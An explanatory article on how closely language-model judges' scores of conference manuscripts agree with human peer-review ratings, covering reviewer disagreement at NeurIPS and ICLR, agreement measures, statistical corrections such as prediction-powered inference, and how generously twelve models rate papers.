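# How well language models' quality scores match human reviewers' ratings, and what happens when the scores are used as rewards

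## What is a model judge, and what are its scores compared with?

A model judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that someone has prompted or trained to grade work. Given instructions and the work to grade, it returns either a score for one piece or a verdict on which of two pieces is better. Model judges are used for work such as essays, research plans and scientific manuscripts, which a program can't check against an answer key the way it can check arithmetic. Manuscripts are convenient for testing judges because human experts have already publicly rated tens of thousands of them.

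The instructions are usually a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted) or the form that human reviewers fill in. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes a typical set-up in which six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5, scored 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. The prompt came from the conference's reviewer guidelines, and the models gave scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including originality and the overall recommendation. Other judges make comparisons instead of giving scores. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, gave GPT-5.5 two reviews of the same paper, one by a human expert and one by Claude Opus 4.8, and had it compare them.

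King and Worthington's comparison is an example of evaluation, the most obvious use of a judge, which means finding out which systems or pieces of work are better without paying experts to read everything. Judges can also help review papers. Verma reports that a system built on GPT-5 wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each paper also received at least two human reviews.

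The remaining use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score of each output is its reward. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CycleResearcher, whose policy writes manuscripts and gets its rewards from CycleReviewer, a judge trained to imitate human review scores. In this setting, a flaw in the scores that would mislead readers of an evaluation instead affects what the policy learns to produce.

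### Where the human ratings come from

Many studies of model judges take their human ratings from two annual machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Both run their reviewing through an online platform, OpenReview. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes the process. Authors submit papers anonymously, and three or four anonymous reviewers each write a report and give a rating. The authors respond in a rebuttal. A discussion follows, in which reviewers can see one another's assessments, and an area chair, who oversees the paper's review, recommends a decision. ICLR's 2026 guide asked reviewers to update their reviews after the discussion. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people that year.

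ICLR is especially useful to researchers because it keeps a public page for every paper, including rejected ones. Few authors publish their NeurIPS rejections, so a test set from NeurIPS consists largely of accepted papers and is skewed towards good work. For both conferences, OpenReview overwrites a reviewer's first rating with the final one, so most datasets contain ratings that reviewers settled on after seeing each other's. ICLR 2026 is an exception because the organisers reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values after a leak of reviewers' identities led to threats and attempts at collusion.

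ICLR's rating scale has also changed repeatedly. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) found from the recorded ratings that reviewers could give any whole number from 1 to 10 in 2017–2019 and 2021, only 1, 3, 6 or 8 in 2020, and 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 from 2022 to 2025. The options were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for 2026, and the 2027 scale has four levels. So a one-point error does not mean the same thing in every year.

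On the 2022–2025 scale, a 5 meant that a paper just missed the bar for acceptance, a 6 that it just cleared it, and an 8 that it clearly belonged at the conference. The steps are uneven, and the smallest is between 5 and 6. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that six in ten first-round ratings in 2025 were a 5 or a 6. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as accepting the papers with the highest average ratings. Under that model, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level would flip the decision on about 30% of submissions.

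To compare a judge with several reviewers, a study needs a single human rating for each paper. Studies usually use the human mean, which is the average of the reviewers' ratings. The mean is public, and averaging cancels some of the reviewers' individual quirks. It also largely determines whether a paper is accepted. Huang's statistical model, which used little more than the mean and spread of the ratings, ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 93% of the time.

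Some studies of model judges compare models with people who had a model's help. In the latest ICLR that Sharma and colleagues examined, about 27% of reviews showed substantial signs of text written by a language model. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help of this kind if reviewers disclose it and also submit their own original assessment.

### Level, spread and order

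Researchers who ask whether a judge's scores are "calibrated" to human ones may mean any of three questions. An invented example with four papers shows how much the answers can differ.

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Generous judge | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Compressed judge | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Scrambled judge | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |

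The generous judge scores too high, with a mean gap (the average of its scores minus the human means) of plus 2, but it separates the papers exactly as the reviewers did. The compressed judge gets the average and the order right, but its scores fall in too narrow a range, which the mean gap doesn't reveal. If it had to give whole-number scores, they would be 5, 5, 6 and 6, and part of the order would be lost. The scrambled judge matches the reviewers in both level and spread but gives the two weakest papers the highest scores. Only a measure of rank agreement, which tests whether two sets of scores put the papers in the same order, would detect this.

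Which fault matters depends on how the scores are used. If the scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, some items can wrongly pass or fail a fixed pass mark, but the top tenth will still be the same items.

Matching human ratings is different from calibration in the forecaster's sense, which concerns stated probabilities: of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which NeurIPS 2021 authors estimated their papers' chances of acceptance. They were poorly calibrated, with a median estimate of about 70% when the acceptance rate was 25.8%. A rating of 6 is not a probability, so a judge could match human ratings perfectly even if its stated confidence was useless.

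### How much reviewers disagree

The best evidence on the noise in human ratings comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first as programme chairs in 2014 and reported it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment at a larger scale in 2021. They gave a random tenth of the papers twice the usual number of reviewers and split those reviewers at random between two copies of each paper, without telling them about the duplication.

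| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement to expect from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

About half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different set of reviewers. Huang points out that people confuse two figures of 50.6%. In 2014 it was the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted, and in 2021 it was the share that the other committee rejected. Much of the disagreement comes from indecision about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written, 48% of the responses were that the paper could have gone either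 way. But the committees were no more consistent about the top papers. In 2021 they picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with three in common.

The 2021 design may have increased disagreement between the committees, because some authors put more effort into defending whichever copy of their paper had the better scores. But the 882 papers also include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and counting these as agreement lowers the disagreement rate. Huang calculates that without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

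Journal reviewers do no better. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) pooled 70 measurements of reviewer agreement from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. Their main measure, the share of the variation in ratings that reviewers of the same manuscript have in common, averaged 0.34, or 0.23 under a method that gives large studies more weight. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, averaged 0.17 in the studies that reported it. Larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published mainly when their figures were high. The estimate of 0.23 is therefore probably closer to the truth than 0.34.

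The NeurIPS correlation of 0.59 is higher than these figures, but it compares averages over whole committees. From that correlation, Huang estimates that the reliability of a single NeurIPS reviewer is 0.26 if each committee had four members and 0.32 if it had three, which is close to the journal figures.

Reviewers' ratings agree more after discussion, which makes them look more reliable. For ICLR 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues found that two ratings of the same paper correlated 0.15 before the rebuttal and 0.33 after it, excluding withdrawn papers. When they simulated the same kind of score changes without any new information about the papers, agreement also rose, but the list of top-scoring papers got slightly worse. The simulation leaves out what reviewers learned from real rebuttals. However, the 2021 NeurIPS experiment also suggests that discussion does little to make ratings more reliable,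 since the correlation between the two committees' ratings rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. Reviewers seem to converge on their own committee's view, which a judge that sees only the manuscript cannot predict.

No one has found an easy way to reduce disagreement by choosing different reviewers, either. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) searched 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway for factors associated with disagreement, such as reviewers' experience and expertise. Most of the effects were small.

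### The limit that noise sets

The human mean for a paper averages only three or four ratings, so it depends on which reviewers the paper happened to get. Even a perfect judge, whose score for every paper equalled the average that an unlimited number of reviewers would give, would not match it.

If the mean ratings of two independent committees correlate at 0.59, the limit for a perfect judge's correlation with either mean is roughly the square root of that, 0.77, because only one side of the comparison contains noise. The limit is lower at ICLR 2027, which has about three reviews per paper and four rating levels. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model, the means of two panels of three correlate at 0.36, so a perfect judge would reach about 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 with such means would be close to that limit.

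Disagreement between reviewers also affects distance and spread. Among the first-round ratings of ICLR 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate a variance of 2.05 between reviewers of the same paper and only 0.49 between papers. Averaging four ratings reduces the reviewer variance to about 0.51, so by this arithmetic even a perfect judge would miss the human mean by nearly 0.6 points on average. Its scores would also have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the human means, because around half of the variance in the human means comes from which reviewers each paper happened to get. Compression is therefore a fault only when a judge's scores are narrower than that.

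Raising the limit by adding reviewers would be slow and take many more reviews. ICLR 2027 would need about 33,000 more to get from 3.1 reviews per paper back to the 3.9 of 2026. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, that increase would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%.

### Agreement is not correctness

Even a noise-free average of human ratings would reflect only what reviewers have in common, which can include shared mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly because both choose papers by the number of references, a bad criterion. Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. Citations are a crude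 measure of merit, but the pattern suggests that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones, and a model judge that copied their scores would have the same weakness.

Disagreement among reviewers can be a good sign. Bornmann and colleagues cite the argument that a panel with low agreement may represent a wider range of views on what makes research valuable, and averaging the panel's ratings hides that range.

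When a model and a reviewer disagree, the model may be right. The human reviewers in King and Worthington's study were well-paid experts chosen by other experts, which is much more care than most conference papers get. Even so, reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This result is about written reviews and doesn't show whether the model's scores are also better, but it means we can't assume that every difference from the human mean is the model's error.

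## How is agreement between a model's scores and human ratings measured?

No single number covers level, spread and order, so careful studies report several. Let A be the judge's score for a paper, H the human mean, and N the number of papers. The mean gap measures level:

mean gap = (1/N) Σ (A − H)

Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a judge that scores half the papers two points too high and the other half two points too low has a mean gap of 0. The mean absolute error ignores the direction of each error:

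mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |A − H|

An error measure includes every kind of disagreement between the model's scores and human ratings, but doesn't show which kind occurred. An error of 1 could arise because the model's scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, because they span too narrow a range, or because they rank the items in a different order than the human ratings do.

Spearman correlation measures order. It replaces the scores in each list with ranks, starting from 1 for the lowest, and tied papers share the average of the ranks they occupy. If r and s are a paper's ranks in the two lists, and r̄ and s̄ are the average ranks, then

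Spearman correlation = Σ (r − r̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ (r − r̄)² × Σ (s − s̄)²]

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Adding two points to every score, or halving every score, doesn't change the result. The simplest way to check spread is to compare the standard deviation of the judge's scores with that of the human means.

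### Two judges and five papers

Suppose that two judges score five papers whose human means are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Paper 5 | Mean gap | Mean absolute error | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | | | |
| Judge A | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Judge B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.35 |

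Judge A is 1.5 points too high on every paper, so its gap and its error are both 1.5. Judge B's errors are +2, +1, 0, 0 and −3. They add up to 0 and have an average size of 1.2, so Judge B looks better on both measures.

But Judge B barely ranks the papers, because it gives four of them the same score of 5. Those four each have rank 2.5, and Paper 4 has rank 5. Subtracting the average rank of 3 gives −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2 and −0.5 for Judge B, and −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for the reviewers. Multiplying each paper's two numbers and adding the products gives 2.5, and dividing that by √(5 × 10) gives 0.35. Of the ten possible pairs of papers, Judge B ties six, orders three correctly and gets one wrong, because it puts Paper 4 above Paper 5.

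Anyone who knows Judge A's offset can subtract 1.5 from its scores and recover the human means exactly. No formula can do this for Judge B, because it would give the same result for all four papers Judge B scored 5.

Judge B has the smaller error because a score near the middle of the scale is rarely very far off. A judge that gave all five papers a 5 without reading them would have an error of 1.4, which also beats Judge A. Real data have the same problem. For first-round ratings at ICLR 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues reported a variance of 0.49 between papers and 2.05 between reviewers of the same paper. With normal distributions and four reviewers per paper, a judge that always gave the average score would miss the human mean by about 0.8 points, compared with nearly 0.6 for a perfect judge. Because this difference is only about 0.2 points, a small error on its own is weak evidence that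 a judge can assess papers.

### Is the judge as close to reviewers as they are to one another?

The same error can be good where reviewers disagree widely and poor where they mostly agree. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, allow for this by comparing the judge with individual reviewers as well as with their average. For each paper they calculate two quantities:

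model-human disagreement = average of |A − reviewer's rating| over the paper's reviewers

human-human disagreement = average of |one reviewer's rating − another's| over all pairs of its reviewers

One way to measure agreement is to divide the average difference between the judge's score and a reviewer's by the average difference between two reviewers' scores, with both averages taken over all papers. If three reviewers give a paper 3, 5 and 6, the pairs differ by 2, 3 and 1 points, an average of 2. A judge that gives the paper a 6 differs from the reviewers by 3, 1 and 0 points, an average of 1.33, so the ratio for this paper is 0.67.

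Qin and colleagues applied this measure to 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. With a basic prompt, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 had a ratio of 1.31 for the overall rating, so its ratings differed more from the reviewers' ratings than those differed from one another. For the quality of presentation, the ratio was 1.00.

A ratio of 1 is easy to achieve, so it doesn't show human-level judgement. A perfect judge adds no noise, so with normally distributed reviewer errors its ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71. Under the ICLR 2025 variances, a judge that gave every paper the average score would get 0.79, which is nearly as good. A ratio well above 1 does mean that something is wrong. The cause could be random error or a constant offset, and only the offset is easy to remove.

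### How reliable is the human mean?

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between papers, as opposed to differences between reviewers of the same paper. For a single rating and for the average of k ratings, it is

ICC(1,1) = variance between papers / (variance between papers + reviewer variance)

ICC(1,k) = variance between papers / (variance between papers + reviewer variance / k)

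The ICLR 2025 variances give an ICC of 0.49 / 2.54 = 0.19 for a single rating and 0.49 / 1.00 = 0.49 for the average of four. Studies that use the human mean as their reference need the ICC for the average, which can differ widely from the ICC for a single rating. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes a collection of speech recordings rated by listeners, reports an ICC of 0.751 for one listener and 0.99 for the average of many.

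These formulas are for the "one-way" ICC, which suits peer review because each paper has its own set of reviewers, so a harsh reviewer only adds noise to the papers they rate. The one-way ICC is less suitable when the same few people rate everything, because it is misleading if some of them are consistently harsher than others. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) makes this point and recommends comparing the one-way ICC with versions that treat harshness separately.

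Qin and colleagues found that the averaged ratings of ICLR 2024 papers had intraclass correlations (ICCs) between 0.60 and 0.73, depending on the research area. Papers on generative models and reinforcement learning had the highest ICCs, and papers on datasets and AI ethics had the lowest. A perfect judge's correlation with the ratings is limited to the square root of the ICC, which is about 0.85 for generative models and 0.78 for ethics. A judge that is equally good in both areas could therefore still show a somewhat lower correlation in ethics.

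These ICCs are well above 0.49, probably largely because ICLR 2024's public ratings date from after the discussion. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between single ratings after discussion was 0.33. This corresponds to an ICC of 0.66 for the average of four ratings, which is in the middle of Qin and colleagues' range.

Dividing a judge's correlation by the square root of the ICC estimates what the correlation would be if the human mean contained no noise. For example, if a judge correlates 0.4 with human means whose ICC is 0.49, the corrected correlation is 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57. The correction is exact only for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, and only if reviewers' errors are independent. Even so, the corrected correlation is fairer than the raw one for comparing judges tested at different conferences.

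### Grouping papers by their human scores

Many studies sort papers into weak, middling and strong groups to see where a model's scores are too high. If they sort by the same mean human rating that they subtract from the model's score, even a perfect model will seem to score weak papers too high and strong ones too low.

Suppose papers average 5. Those with a human mean of 3 include some that really are that weak and others that were unlucky with their reviewers. Under the ICLR 2025 variances, about half the distance from the average is luck, so an unlimited number of reviewers would give these papers about 4. A perfect judge would do the same and appear about one point too generous. It would give papers with a human mean of 7 about 6 and appear about one point too harsh. This is regression to the mean, and it happens whenever people select items by a noisy measurement and then measure them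 again.

Qin and colleagues, who also grouped papers by human mean, point out that this comparison uses the human score twice, once to group the papers and once to calculate the gap. Among papers with a human mean of h, the average gap is the judge's average score minus h, so it shrinks as h rises unless the judge's scores rise as fast. In the example, a perfect judge's scores rise only half as fast as h. Some of the apparent overscoring of weak papers in such studies may be real, but we can't tell how much from the size of the gap in each group.

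This can be fixed by grouping papers by a rating that isn't used elsewhere in the comparison. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, picked one reviewer of each paper at random, grouped papers by that reviewer's rating, and compared the model's scores with the remaining reviewers' ratings. If reviewers' errors are independent, a low rating from the held-out reviewer is not evidence that the others were harsh, so a perfect judge has a gap of 0 in every group.

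The drawback of this method is that one rating is a poor guide to quality. With an ICC of 0.19, papers that the held-out reviewer rated 3 would deserve about 4.6 on average, so the groups differ much less in quality than in rating. The method also works less well with ratings from after the discussion, because a harsh reviewer may have pulled the others' ratings down, in which case some of the false generosity returns.

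Rank agreement also depends on which papers are grouped together. Papers within a narrow band of quality differ less, so the same amount of noise hides more of the real difference between them. A judge's correlation will therefore usually be lower among accepted papers alone than among all submissions, even if the judge is equally good at both. Selecting papers from the extremes raises the correlation. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) sampled 50 clear accepts, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear rejects, so a correlation over that sample would be higher than over a random selection of submissions.

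### Papers and reviews that the model has already seen

ICLR's papers, reviews and decisions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. It could then partly recall how reviewers received a paper instead of assessing it. This would usually inflate the measured agreement, so good agreement from such a model is hard to interpret, though poor agreement is still informative.

Researchers can avoid testing a model on reviews it was trained on by using an older model or newer papers. Sharma and colleagues generated reviews with GPT-4o because they thought GPT-5 had probably trained on the original reviews. Alharbi chose ICLR 2026, whose submission deadline of September 2025 was later than the training data of both models tested. Either choice tends to mean testing models that newer ones have already surpassed. The newest models can be safely tested only on the most recent conference,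 which stops being suitable once later models train on it.

### Different versions and different scales

The judge may not have scored the same version of a paper that the reviewers read. Alharbi explains that the public file for an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final version, which the authors prepared after the reviews, while the public file for a rejected paper is the version reviewers saw. A judge working from public files therefore scores improved versions of the accepted papers but the submitted versions of the rejected ones. This can raise the mean gap for accepted papers and make the judge seem better at telling the two groups apart. The final version may also name the conference in its page headers, which reveals the decision, so Alharbi cropped the headers out. The submitted versions of accepted papers are hard to find afterwards. A search of the Internet Archive recovered only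 16.

Most model judges give whole-number scores, but these are compared with averages of human ratings. If three reviewers give a paper 5, 6 and 6, the mean is 5.67, which no whole number can match. Qin and colleagues note that the share of exact matches depends on this difference. Rounding alone adds an error of up to half a point, and it creates ties, which limit rank agreement.

Averaging reviewers' ratings also narrows the spread of the human scores. Under the ICLR 2025 variances, the standard deviation is 1.6 for single ratings and 1.0 for averages of four. A model whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 would therefore look too narrowly spread when compared with single ratings, but not when compared with averages.

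The judge's scale may also differ from the reviewers'. Alharbi's judges could give any score from 1 to 10, while reviewers at ICLR 2026 could give only even numbers, so a reviewer who thought a paper was slightly better than a 6 could not give it a 7. Some of the gap between such scores may come from the different scales rather than from differences in opinion.

### Correcting an average with a few human ratings

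Sometimes researchers want to estimate an average over many papers, such as the share of an AI system's manuscripts that human reviewers would approve. Having people rate every paper would be expensive, and the judge model's average is biased. Researchers can instead use human ratings of a random sample to estimate the bias, then subtract it from the judge model's average.

The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for machine-learning predictions in general. Suppose that N papers have only a judge's score and another n papers have both a judge's score and a human rating. Then

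corrected average = judge's average on the N papers − mean gap on the n papers

95% interval = corrected average ± 1.96 √(variance of the gaps / n + variance of the judge's scores / N)

N is usually large, so the width of the interval depends mainly on how much the gap between the model's score and the human rating varies from paper to paper. A constant offset doesn't affect the result, because the subtraction removes it.

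The method doesn't require an accurate judge, but its basic form assumes that both sets of papers are random samples from the same population. If people rate only the papers that are difficult for the judge, the correction will be wrong. The judge must also be independent of the human ratings used to correct it, so researchers who tune a prompt on those ratings need a fresh sample to measure the gap.

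However, a poor judge can make the interval wider than the human ratings would give by themselves. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected average = human average on the n papers + λ × (judge's average on the N papers − judge's average on the n papers)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. When N is much larger than n, the best λ reduces the variance to (1 − r²) times what the human ratings alone would give, where r is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. The judge is therefore useful only to the extent that its scores rise and fall with the human ratings, since the subtraction corrects for the level of its scores and λ adjusts for their spread.

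Noise in human ratings therefore also limits how much a judge can help. Under the ICLR 2025 variances, even a perfect judge would correlate only 0.7 with the average of four ratings, so using it would make 100 human-rated papers about as informative as 196 without it.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to search results, where people judge individual documents but the quality measure covers a whole query.

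### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

If the judge only approves or rejects papers, another option is to correct for its two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of good papers that it approves, and its specificity is the share of bad papers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. If θ is the true share of good papers,

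judge's approval rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Researchers estimate the sensitivity and specificity from papers that people have also assessed, treating the human verdict as the truth.

Suppose that people would approve 40% of a system's papers, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, as in Lee and colleagues' simulations. The judge approves 0.9 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 54% of papers. The formula converts this back to (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 40%. Prediction-powered inference gives the same answer if the judge's approval rate is 14 percentage points too high on the human-rated sample, because it subtracts those 14 points from 54%.

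The methods differ in precision. The table assumes that the judge assesses 1,000 papers and that both people and the judge assess another 200. It uses variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 54% | ± 3.1 points |
| 200 human verdicts alone | 40% | ± 6.8 points |
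| Prediction-powered inference | 40% | ± 6.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 40% | ± 5.7 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 40% | ± 10.6 points |

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest interval, but it excludes the right answer. PPI++ is the only correction that improves on ignoring the judge, and the improvement is small. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity.

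Lee and colleagues also worked out when their correction beats using human verdicts alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even with unlimited judge verdicts, and the true share must not be too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it.

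A correction based on sensitivity and specificity still works when the share of good papers changes. Suppose the system improves, so that people would now approve 70% of its papers and the judge approves 72%. Subtracting the old gap of 14 points gives 58%, which is too low, but the formula gives (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 70%.

It works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they may not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having Mistral Large mark biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

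Because the formula divides by J, a low J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In simulations with a large enough mismatch, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw verdicts. Fiedler advises collecting human ratings for each model and checking that J is similar before sharing a correction between them. The same caution applies to a policy in training, because its outputs change as it learns and an old sample of human ratings may no longer reflect the judge's errors.

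All these methods correct averages without changing any single paper's score or the order of the papers. They can make an evaluation more trustworthy, but they can't make a poor judge's scores good rewards.

### Can a judge replace a human reviewer?

Another approach tests whether a judge is at least as good as one more human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes such a test, which requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks, item by item, whether the judge or the omitted rater is closer to the remaining raters. The judge beats the omitted rater if it is closer about as often, within a margin that allows for the judge's lower cost. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction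 for multiple tests.

In experiments with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. But a model can be close to other raters and still order items poorly. On SummEval, in which experts rate summaries from 1 to 5, the small model Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with human ratings of the six models (0.12) but the highest probability of being at least as close to the other raters as a human rater is (0.62). GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) but a probability of only 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven distribution of ratings.

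Peer review would have the same problem. A judge that gives every paper the same average score could do well on this test without reading any of them. Under the ICLR 2025 variances, its average squared distance from a reviewer is only 2.5, compared with 4.1 between two reviewers of the same paper.

The test also needs the same people to rate many of the same items, which conference reviewers don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its test repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's and checks how much agreement changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, almost certainly rises by less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.3 among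 the human raters, disagreement is 0.7, so alpha must fall by less than 0.07 when the judge is included. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of them paper reviews. Models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. The result depended mostly on the task, with every model passing on restaurant reviews and none on judging persuasion.

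Because the margin grows with human disagreement, the test becomes too easy when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge with compressed scores would pass at higher levels of human agreement than a random one. If alpha is calculated from squared differences, a judge that gives every paper the average score halves the agreement, and with a large sample it passes whenever human agreement is below about 0.17. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between reviewers' ratings rose from 0.15 in the first round, which is below that level, to 0.33 after discussion, which is above it, but only because reviewers had by then seen one another's scores.

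## Do models rate manuscripts more generously than human reviewers do?

Most models give manuscripts higher scores than human reviewers do, often by one or two points on a ten-point scale. But some recent models give scores that match or fall below the reviewers', and the same model can look generous in one study and strict in another, depending largely on the prompt.

### Twelve models on the same papers

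*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. It had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. All the models got the same instructions and the rating scale of the paper's conference. Most were small or cheap versions. Of the nine from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, only GPT-5.4 was a full-size model.

Most of the 12 models rated papers above the human mean. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rated them higher than the reviewers did by an average of 1.50 points on ICLR 2023, 1.81 on ICLR 2025 and 2.43 on NeurIPS 2022. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen models from Alibaba also gave ratings far above the reviewers' ratings. But GPT-5.4 rated papers 0.45 points below the reviewers on ICLR 2023 and 0.54 below them on ICLR 2025, and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, rated papers below the reviewers at all three conferences.

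Li and colleagues also report how many papers each model rated below 8. The table shows the remainder, the share rated 8 (a clear accept at ICLR) or higher.

| Model | Released | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 72% | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3% | 12% | 4% |
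| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 53% | 74% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 56% | 71% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 52% | 72% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0% | 47% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 52% | 91% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 71% | 94% | 91% |

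ICLR had rejected about a quarter of the 2025 papers in this sample, so Llama must have given most of the rejected papers an 8 or more too. Newer models are not always stricter. OpenAI's GPT-5 models gave far fewer high ratings than its earlier models, but Google's three models, released over 11 months, hardly differ.

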